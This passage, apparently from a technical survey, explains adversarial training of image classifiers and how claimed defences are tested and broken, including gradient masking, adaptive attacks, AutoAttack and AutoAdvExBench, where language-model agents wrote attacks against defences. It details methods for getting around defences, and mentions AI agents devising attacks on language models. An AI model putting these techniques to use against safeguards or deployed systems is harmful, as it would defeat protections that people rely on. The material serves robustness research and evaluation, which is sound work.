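When Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in deep networks, they also trained networks on them. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training set and kept replacing a random part of the pool with new ones. A small network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2 percent of unaltered test digits. A network of the same size misclassified 1.6 percent with weight decay alone, which penalises large weights, and about 1.3 percent with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on them. Examples for the higher layers seemed more useful than altered digits. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary digits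 and did not report whether the network resisted new attacks.

The L-BFGS search was too slow to run on every image at every training step, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method instead. Their training loss is the average of the loss on the original image and the loss on its altered version:

½ loss(θ, x, y) + ½ loss(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)), y)

This method computes each perturbation from the network's current weights, because a stored example may no longer cause an error after a few training updates.

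### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as a single optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training applied to the worst loss in the permitted set. Problems of this form have been studied in statistics and robust optimisation since Abraham Wald's work around 1940.

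The loss in this objective is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the worst loss for an image is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every permitted perturbation, so that image has no adversarial example. PGD cannot give this guarantee, because it finds only a lower bound on the worst loss.

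The training loop has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image, starting from a random point in the permitted set.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
4. Discard the perturbations and repeat with another batch.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2 brightness levels each, with a budget of 8 levels. They did not restart the search within a batch, because every image comes up many times during training and gets a new starting point each time. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised accuracy against 20-step PGD from 3.5 to 45.8 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2 to 87.3 percent.

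Network size also matters, because the decision boundary has to avoid a whole box around each image. A narrower CIFAR-10 network reached only 79.4 percent clean accuracy and 43.7 percent robust accuracy. On MNIST, the smallest networks learned the task with ordinary training but gave every digit the same label with PGD training.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this is correct. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image and φ(θ) its maximum over δ in Δ. Suppose that Δ is closed and bounded, that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and is continuous, and that a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

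∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

A small change in θ changes the loss at the old δ* and also moves the best δ slightly. The shift in δ has no first-order effect on φ because δ* already maximised the loss. For example, let g = θδ − δ²/2, where θ and δ are single numbers. The maximum is at δ = θ, so φ = θ²/2, which has slope θ. Differentiating g with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which also equals θ at the maximum.

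Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly. Units that output zero for negative inputs make the slope of the loss change abruptly at some points. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points take up no volume, so training should practically never land on one. PGD may also stop at a local maximum, which is a more serious problem. They argue that the theorem still holds within a smaller set where that maximum is the highest point. A small enough update then lowers the worst loss in the smaller set, but a higher maximum elsewhere may stay the same or rise.

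The theorem also guarantees less when several perturbations tie for the maximum. The slope of φ in a direction h is then the largest value of h · ∇_θ g among the tied perturbations, so a step that lowers the loss at one of them may raise it at another. For example, the maximum of θδ for δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ ties, and any change in θ raises the maximum. Mądry and colleagues state that the negative gradient at any maximiser is a descent direction, but their proof shows only that moving along the positive gradient raises φ. Exact ties are probably rare in deep networks, but PGD runs from different starting points end far apart with almost equal losses, so near-ties are common. Still, the adversarial loss fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, which supports the method better than the theorem does.

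### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes needs no inner search. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score w·x + b. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is correct. The worst perturbation within the L-infinity budget is δ = −yε sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, the shift that Goodfellow and colleagues derived. With the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), adversarial training becomes

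minimise over w and b: the average of log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

An image now needs a margin above ε‖w‖₁ to be safe, whereas before it needed only a margin above zero. Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies both the margin and the threshold by ten, so the classifier has to change which inputs it relies on instead.

Suppose training gives a small weight of size t to an input xᵢ that had none. If the weight has the right sign, the average margin rises by t times the size of the average of y·xᵢ, and the requirement rises by tε. The weight therefore helps only if the size of that average exceeds ε. The exact condition uses a weighted average in which poorly classified images count for more. Adversarial training thus gives weakly informative inputs zero weight, even if many of them together would predict the label very well.

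Mądry and colleagues found a similar simplification in their robust MNIST network. It used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single nonzero weight, so the layer did little more than compare each pixel with a threshold. The output of such a filter doesn't change if the pixel stays below the threshold, which suits black-and-white digits. Mądry and colleagues then tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

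### Why one-step training can fail

Since the inner search gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, training can reduce the measured loss in two ways. It can remove adversarial examples from the permitted set, or it can make the search miss them. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and measured its accuracy, in percent, at a budget of 8 levels:

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
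|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| One-step adversarial | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD adversarial | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

The network trained on one-step attacks classified attacked images more accurately than unaltered ones, which is a clear warning sign. The attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation and produces only a narrow range of patterns, so the network can learn to recognise the label from the pattern. This effect is called label leaking. The problem is milder at small perturbation budgets, because the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD.

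One-step training can work with some precautions. *Fast is better than free* (2020) starts the single step from a random point. On RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, its network reached 43.21 percent robust accuracy, close to the 44.04 percent of a network by Mądry and colleagues.

Single-step attacks are attractive because they need less computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that with a 10-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

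### Robust overfitting

Longer training can also make a network less robust. Rice and colleagues drew attention to this effect, now known as robust overfitting, in 2020. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates it with a medium-sized network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD. After 100 passes through the training set, the training program made smaller weight updates, and robust accuracy on test images jumped, then fell substantially as training continued.

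The simplest remedy is to save the weights when robust accuracy peaks on a separate set of images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that changing the attack's objective also eliminates the decline. The attack maximises the lead of a wrong class over the correct one, while training still minimises the usual loss. Because the attack and training now optimise different quantities, the problem is no longer strictly a min-max problem.

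### Protection outside the trained threat model

Adversarial training protects best against the perturbations used in training. The robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained on perturbations of size up to 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when attacks went slightly beyond that limit.

Changing the norm can matter as much. Two linear classifiers of CIFAR-10 images can both have absolute weights that sum to 1, even if one puts all its weight on a single pixel value and the other weights all 3,072 equally. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers both margins by 0.031. An L2 attack with a budget of 0.5 lowers the first margin by 0.5 and the second by 0.009. L-infinity training penalises only the sum of absolute weights, so it penalises both classifiers equally, although the first is 55 times as sensitive to the L2 attack.

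Adversarially trained networks can do worse than ordinary ones on natural changes such as fog. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, the software that accompanies the ranking, tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4 percent correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones between 22.0 and 38.8 percent. Fog is an unfavourable case, because adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions, which also includes noise and blur. That average can hide poor performance in fog, so fog should be tested separately where it matters.

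A network's design affects how broadly adversarial training protects it. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the layer that cuts a picture into patches with a short series of convolutions, which are small filters applied across the whole picture. Together with changes to the training procedure, this improved robustness to L-infinity attacks, the kind used in training. Robustness to L1 and L2 attacks, which were not used in training, improved even more.

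### TRADES

The min-max objective gives developers no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, adds one. It divides the errors under attack into two groups: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. The loss has a term for each:

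loss(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in Δ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network outputs for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ. The second term does not use the label, so it penalises any change in the network's answer, whether or not the answer was right. A larger β puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues set it to 5. The inner search has to start slightly away from x, because the divergence is at its minimum at x and its gradient there is zero.

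The original TRADES network has 84.92 percent clean accuracy and 53.08 percent robust accuracy on RobustBench. The network of Mądry and colleagues, with the same architecture and almost the same budget, has 87.14 and 44.04 percent. TRADES therefore gained about 9 points of robust accuracy and lost about 2 points of clean accuracy. Some of the gain may have come from other details of training, since Rice and colleagues reached 53.42 percent robust accuracy without TRADES, although with a wider network. Talluri notes a later finding that TRADES can cause gradient masking under some settings, in which case a weak attack would exaggerate its benefit.

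### Why clean accuracy falls

Bunzel measured the loss of clean accuracy across 186 defended networks. Where results were available for an ordinarily trained network with exactly the same architecture, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The average drop was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 under the L2 budget of 0.5. These figures are approximate because the accuracies of the ordinarily trained networks came from published results with varying training methods.

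Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that such a loss can be inherent in the task. In an example with invented numbers, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input equals the label 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. A hundred weak inputs each equal 0.3 times the label plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the weak inputs reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.87 percent of the time. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.6 can shift the mean of every weak input from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, and the average then has the right sign only 0.13 percent of the time. The strong input keeps its sign, because it is always +1 or −1 and a change of 0.6 cannot move it past zero.

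Every other classifier faces the same conflict. The strong input is misleading in 5 percent of cases, so a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can be wrong in at most a fifth of these and must follow the weak inputs in at least four fifths. The attacker can make the remaining 95 percent of cases look just like the misleading ones, but with the label reversed. The classifier then follows the weak inputs to the wrong answer in at least four fifths of them, so its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95 percent, or 19 percent. Adversarial training of a linear classifier drops the weak inputs, because their average agreement with the label, 0.3, is below the budget. The resulting classifier has 95 percent accuracy with or without the attack.

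The example proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but not that it is unavoidable for photographs. Schmidt and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2018, that robust classification may need far more training data. In a simple statistical model, they showed that a single example can be enough to train an accurate classifier, while the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each input. If this explanation is right, more data should reduce the loss of accuracy, and it has done so in part. RobustBench lists two networks with the same architecture from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Additional training images raised clean accuracy from 85.29 to 91.10 percent and robust accuracy from 57.14 to 65.87 percent, so the trade-off had not already reached its limit.

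Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that real images contain non-robust features, which resemble the weak inputs of the example. These are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, summarise an experiment that supports this. Each training image was perturbed towards a wrong class and labelled as that class. A person would consider the whole set mislabelled, yet a network trained on it learned to classify ordinary images correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify the classes. Adversarial training stops a network from using these patterns, which would explain the loss of clean accuracy.

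Gorton and Lewis place more emphasis on how a network stores its features. A layer with n units can represent more than n features if only a few are active at a time, an arrangement called superposition. The features then cannot all have perpendicular directions, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can add up many of these small effects, much as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more superposition generally meant greater vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Less superposition would leave room for fewer features, which could lower clean accuracy.

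The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed. Instead, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's activity down into a small number of active features. These reproduced the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of less robust ones, which suggests that robust networks have less superposition.

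*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) combines the two accounts. It argues that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to represent. On artificial data, where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. The two accounts may therefore be compatible. Non-robust features would explain what the network loses, and superposition would explain how those losses change its internal representation.

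Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They examined the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural photographs of a class had about 20. A set with that many dimensions passes close to almost every image, so a small change to an image is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions tended to have higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than the photographs.

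The correlation between dimension and vulnerability may be partly a product of the method. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network became confident. A vulnerable network becomes confident after only a slight change to the noise, so the samples keep most of its original spread. The high dimension may therefore be another measure of vulnerability more than an explanation of it.

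### What more data and larger networks have achieved

The table shows selected RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under the strongest attack known for each network. All the networks are WideResNets, a common design. The first number in each network's name is its depth and the second is its width.

| Network and year | Additional training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
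|---|---|---|---|
| 34-10, PGD training, 2017 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 34-10, TRADES, 2019 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 70-16, 2020 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 70-16, 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 70-16, 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 94-16, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 13 points across the three networks of size 70-16, so much of the progress came from data. The quality of the synthetic images mattered more than their number, since the 2023 network used half as many as the 2021 network and did better on both measures. The last row is the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which still led the ranking in April 2026. The network with 75.28 percent in Bunzel's comparison is a modified version of it, and a stronger attack has since lowered that figure to 73.10 percent.

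Networks are still less robust on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the leading network on RobustBench has 75.22 percent clean accuracy and 42.66 percent robust accuracy. RobustBench has no ImageNet results from before 2019. The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison has 78.80 percent clean accuracy and 62.12 percent robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR-10. It uses the same modification as the network with the inflated CIFAR-10 figure, so its true robust accuracy may also be lower. Scale also helps on ImageNet, where *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) used larger networks and more data to raise the previous robustness record under the L-infinity norm by 11.4 percentage points.

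To predict how far scale can go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on sets of 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of images. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. The other constants come from the fit, and B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. The formula helped them use computation better. For the same amount of training computation as the 2023 network in the table, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59 percent robust accuracy by training on more images.

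The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, even with perfectly realistic synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the paper's best network. Extrapolating across nearly nine powers of ten is very uncertain, but the result suggests that scale alone is an impractical route to full robustness.

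Some of the answers still counted as errors may be reasonable, because an attack can change what an image appears to show. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. They judged 727 of these images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39 percent of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90 percent, close to the predicted limit. Only three people took part, all from the research team, so the closeness to the predicted limit could be a coincidence.

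The invalid images undermine the assumption behind the perturbation budget, that a change of 8/255 leaves the correct answer the same. The assumption holds well enough for ordinary networks, because noise too faint to notice usually fools them. But to fool a highly robust network, an attack often has to make the picture look like something else. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that attacks during training can also create invalid images, in which case adversarial training teaches the network some wrong labels.

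## How can a robust network be told apart from a failed attack?

Every robust accuracy in the last section depends on the attack used to measure it. A high figure may mean that the network is robust, or only that the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. Researchers have often mistaken a failed attack for robustness. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

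### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method changes softmax, the function that turns the logits z into probabilities, by dividing every logit by a constant T called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. The developer then trains a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities in place of the labels. When the second network is put to use, its temperature is set back to 1.

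Papernot and colleagues tested the second network with an attack that changes up to 112 input values by large amounts. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10, with little effect on clean accuracy. The gradients' average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input. They had shown that a higher temperature shrinks the gradient when the logits stay the same, and they expected the weights to keep this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1.

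But a network trained at a temperature of 100 has to learn logits about 100 times as large to give the correct class a probability near 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average total of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

These large logits remove the gradient. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the image is

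∇loss = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong ones. Suppose the correct logit leads a wrong one by 10. The wrong class then has a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. If all the logits become 100 times larger, the limit is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Once p_y is exactly 1 and every other probability is exactly 0, the whole gradient is zero. Yet the decision boundary has not moved, because the largest logit is still the largest after all of them are multiplied by 100.

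After Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the temperature T before computing the gradient and made two smaller changes to the attack, it succeeded on 96.4 percent of attempts on MNIST. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, their logit-based attack succeeded every time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average perturbation was larger than for ordinary networks, with an L2 length of 2.2 instead of 1.76 on MNIST and 0.60 instead of 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have helped a little, but far less than the original figures suggested. Across temperatures from 1 to 100, perturbation size had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), although the older attack failed more often as the temperature rose.

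They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence. With a large enough margin, these examples fooled the distilled network almost every time. They advised anyone whose defence stops an attack to find out why the attack fails, since the reason may be as superficial as rounding.

### Three ways to spoil a gradient

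Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients fail to guide an attack to adversarial examples that exist. Masking can arise during training, or a defence's design can make it unavoidable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the second kind obfuscated gradients. They examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

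The first type, shattered gradients, occurs when some step of the defence has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. An attacker can get around this by running the image through the real defence but computing the gradient as if that step were a similar smooth function. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. When the step only cleans up the image, as JPEG compression does, its output is close to its input, so the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth function in the forward calculation as well works much worse, presumably because the attacker is then searching against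 a different network.

A CIFAR-10 classifier that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80 percent. A new, stronger attack lowered it to 30 percent, below the 47 percent that adversarial training alone achieved. The encoding made the defence worse because the classifier had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

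Defences that use randomness cause the second type, stochastic gradients. If the defence resizes each image at random, a gradient computed for one size may be little use for the next. The attacker can instead average the gradient over many random draws t₁, …, tₙ, a method known as expectation over transformation:

∇E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

One defence resized and padded images at random. An attack that averaged over many random patterns reduced its accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero, although the defence's designers had dismissed such an attack as computationally impossible. Another defence switched off random units in the network, and averaging over ten draws per step was enough to defeat it.

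Randomness can help an attacker who can keep trying. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found a randomised classifier that mislabelled unaltered images of digits 5 to 10 percent of the time. At a 5 percent error rate, submitting the same image 50 times gives a 92 percent chance of at least one error. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible, in use and in testing.

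The third type is vanishing and exploding gradients, which often arise when a defence processes the image in many rounds, each using the output of the one before. The gradient through the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its rounds. A hundred slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred slopes of 1.1 to nearly 14,000. PixelDefend, a defence of this type, replaces each image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. Its reported accuracy of 46 percent fell to 9 percent when Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient that avoided the long chain. An attacker can also ignore the chain by searching only among images that the defence would leave unchanged. A simulated run of a controller is also a long chain, and its gradients can fail for the same reason.

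### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Almost no defences came with such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and, with existing techniques, substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. A common mistake had been to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without redesigning it for the new one.

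One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask gradients. In the tested version, each layer of the network keeps only the largest tenth of its outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, making the network's scores jump. The designers reported a robust accuracy of 50.0 percent for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255.

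Tramèr and colleagues first looked for weaknesses in the original tests. The gradient attacks had used only 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. The black-box tests had used only examples transferred from other networks, and such examples are often weak. Attacks designed for the L2 norm had done almost as well as those designed for the L-infinity norm, even though the results were scored in the L-infinity norm.

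Next, they ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. In a plot along a random direction, the network's scores stayed flat for a short distance, jumped, and stayed flat again, all within a change of 0.1 percent to the input. This explained the attack's behavior, because a gradient describes only the flat stretch where the search is.

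They therefore estimated the average slope over a larger neighbourhood, about as wide as the perturbation budget. The attack took 100 steps and used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the slope at each step, or about two million perturbed copies per image. It reduced robust accuracy from 50.0 to 0.16 percent. As with thermometer encoding, the network was far less robust than adversarial training alone would have made it.

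A search can also fail when the gradients are good but the objective is wrong. Another of the thirteen defences rejects an image if adding noise changes its logits in an unusual way. It can detect PGD, which makes the network extremely confident in the wrong class. It can also detect attacks that minimise the perturbation, because they stop just past the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an unaltered image from another class and searched for a perturbation that would match that image's logits. The designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4 percent, but the defence detected at most 17 percent of these attacks, and none when the search also averaged over the noise.

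No single method worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack

Even so, a good automatic test can catch many mistakes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noted that researchers often chose poor settings for their attacks, such as an unsuitable step size. They designed AutoAttack to run without any tuning. It consists of four attacks:

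- Auto-PGD with the usual loss starts with a step of twice the budget. At set points it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and then continues from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a second loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn. This loss divides the gap between two logits by the spread among the largest ones, so multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged. The scaling that defeated attacks on distilled networks therefore has no effect on it.
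- The fast adaptive boundary attack, a relative of DeepFool, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Any one of them can greatly overstate a network's robustness. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy only to 89.48 percent with the usual loss, but to zero with the second loss. Square Attack overstated the robust accuracy of one network by 70 percentage points, and the boundary attack overstated that of another by 59. The four attacks have different weaknesses, and for every network tested, at least one of them worked well. In 8 of 49 cases, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy more than 30 percentage points below the reported figure.

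A proof of robustness occasionally shows how much an attack could have missed. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32 percent. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96 percent, so the attack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64 percent of the test images.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, because its attacks do not change with the defence. It left k-winners-take-all with an accuracy of 18.50 percent, compared with 0.16 percent under the attack by Tramèr and colleagues. The two networks may not have been identical, but someone who saw only the first figure might have thought the defence gave some protection. Designers can also adjust a defence, deliberately or not, until AutoAttack's four attacks fail. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

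RobustBench lists both the AutoAttack result and a model's lowest accuracy under any known attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used a program to choose the combination of attacks.

### Signs of a broken search

A tester can often detect a bad search by comparing it with one that ought to do no better. Most of these warning signs come from Athalye and colleagues:

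- A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack. With the same budget, the multi-step attack can reach any point that the single step can. If it finds fewer errors, it has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so extra knowledge should never hurt. Examples transferred from another network had reduced the accuracy of the thermometer-encoded classifier to 67 percent, when the designers' white-box attack left 80 percent.
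- Random search finds errors that gradients miss. Random perturbations of an image mostly cancel out, so they should rarely succeed where a gradient attack fails. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack left 20.44 percent accuracy and the two versions of Auto-PGD left 32.34 and 39.99 percent. For a controller with four inputs, random search may do as well as a gradient even when nothing is wrong, so only a clear win for random search is suspicious.
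- Success stays below 100 percent with an unlimited budget. The attacker could then replace the image with one from another class. Even a budget of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1, is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives all of these the same label, so it can be right for only about a tenth of images in ten equal classes.
- Success does not rise with the budget. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, plus many more. Robust accuracy should therefore fall as the budget grows, and should eventually fall a long way.
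- More steps or restarts keep finding errors. The search has not yet converged, and the measured accuracy is still too high. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeating an attack can often lower accuracy by 10 percent or more.

A search that shows none of these signs may still be inadequate. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning in the published tests of the noise-based detector, partly because its designers reported little beyond detection rates. They found the weakness by working out what the detector measured and what an attack would need to do to avoid detection.

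### Automating the adaptive attack

AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can attack defences against adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 working implementations of published image defences and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that turns the images into adversarial examples. The attack counts as successful if the defence's accuracy falls below half its original level.

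In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best agent at attacking the published defences. It broke 11 of the 51, or 21 percent, and 13 of the 24 simplified ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified defences, or 75 percent, but only about 13 percent of the published ones. A tester who used only the simplified defences would have wrongly concluded that the older model was better at attacking published ones.

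The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 defences to process images in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, carried out a useful one-step attack on 13 and completed a PGD attack on 11. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had tried to compute a gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. The agents never found a remedy when the gradients existed but pointed in useless directions.

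A score of 100 percent may be impossible because some of the defences use adversarial training and may really be robust. For instance, the original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps just over half its clean accuracy under the strongest known attack.

These results are for models from early 2025. More recently, in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Its results weaken the claim of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, although it did not re-test the image defences.

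*AutoDojo* (2026) found that language-model defences, too, often look much stronger on fixed tests than they are.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluation is becoming harder as research moves from classifiers to language models. An image attack has a precise aim, a bounded set of perturbations and a smooth loss to follow, and anyone can check the resulting label. Even so, robustness to small perturbations remains largely unsolved. Attacks on language models usually have no bound, and words cannot change by small amounts. Success may mean producing "harmful" text, which has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge it. Many commercial models also change without notice, so results are difficult to reproduce.

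The quality of the search is also harder to judge. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that simple gradient methods broke image defences more effectively than any human could, whereas skilled people still routinely outperformed automated attacks on language models. The tests of controllers described here avoid some of these difficulties, because a program can check whether a pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical, and sensor readings and forces can change by small amounts. The tester must still choose a realistic bound and find a search that works over many time steps.

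## When does a network's error become a failure of the system it controls?

When a network gives a wrong output, the system it controls may recover within a few steps, settle slightly off course or crash, depending on the control loop in which the error occurs.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Suppose a system should stay at a target, and let e be its deviation from that target. Without control, the deviation grows by 10 percent per step. A controller observes the deviation and removes k times its size at each step:

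eₜ₊₁ = 1.1eₜ − keₜ = aeₜ, where a = 1.1 − k

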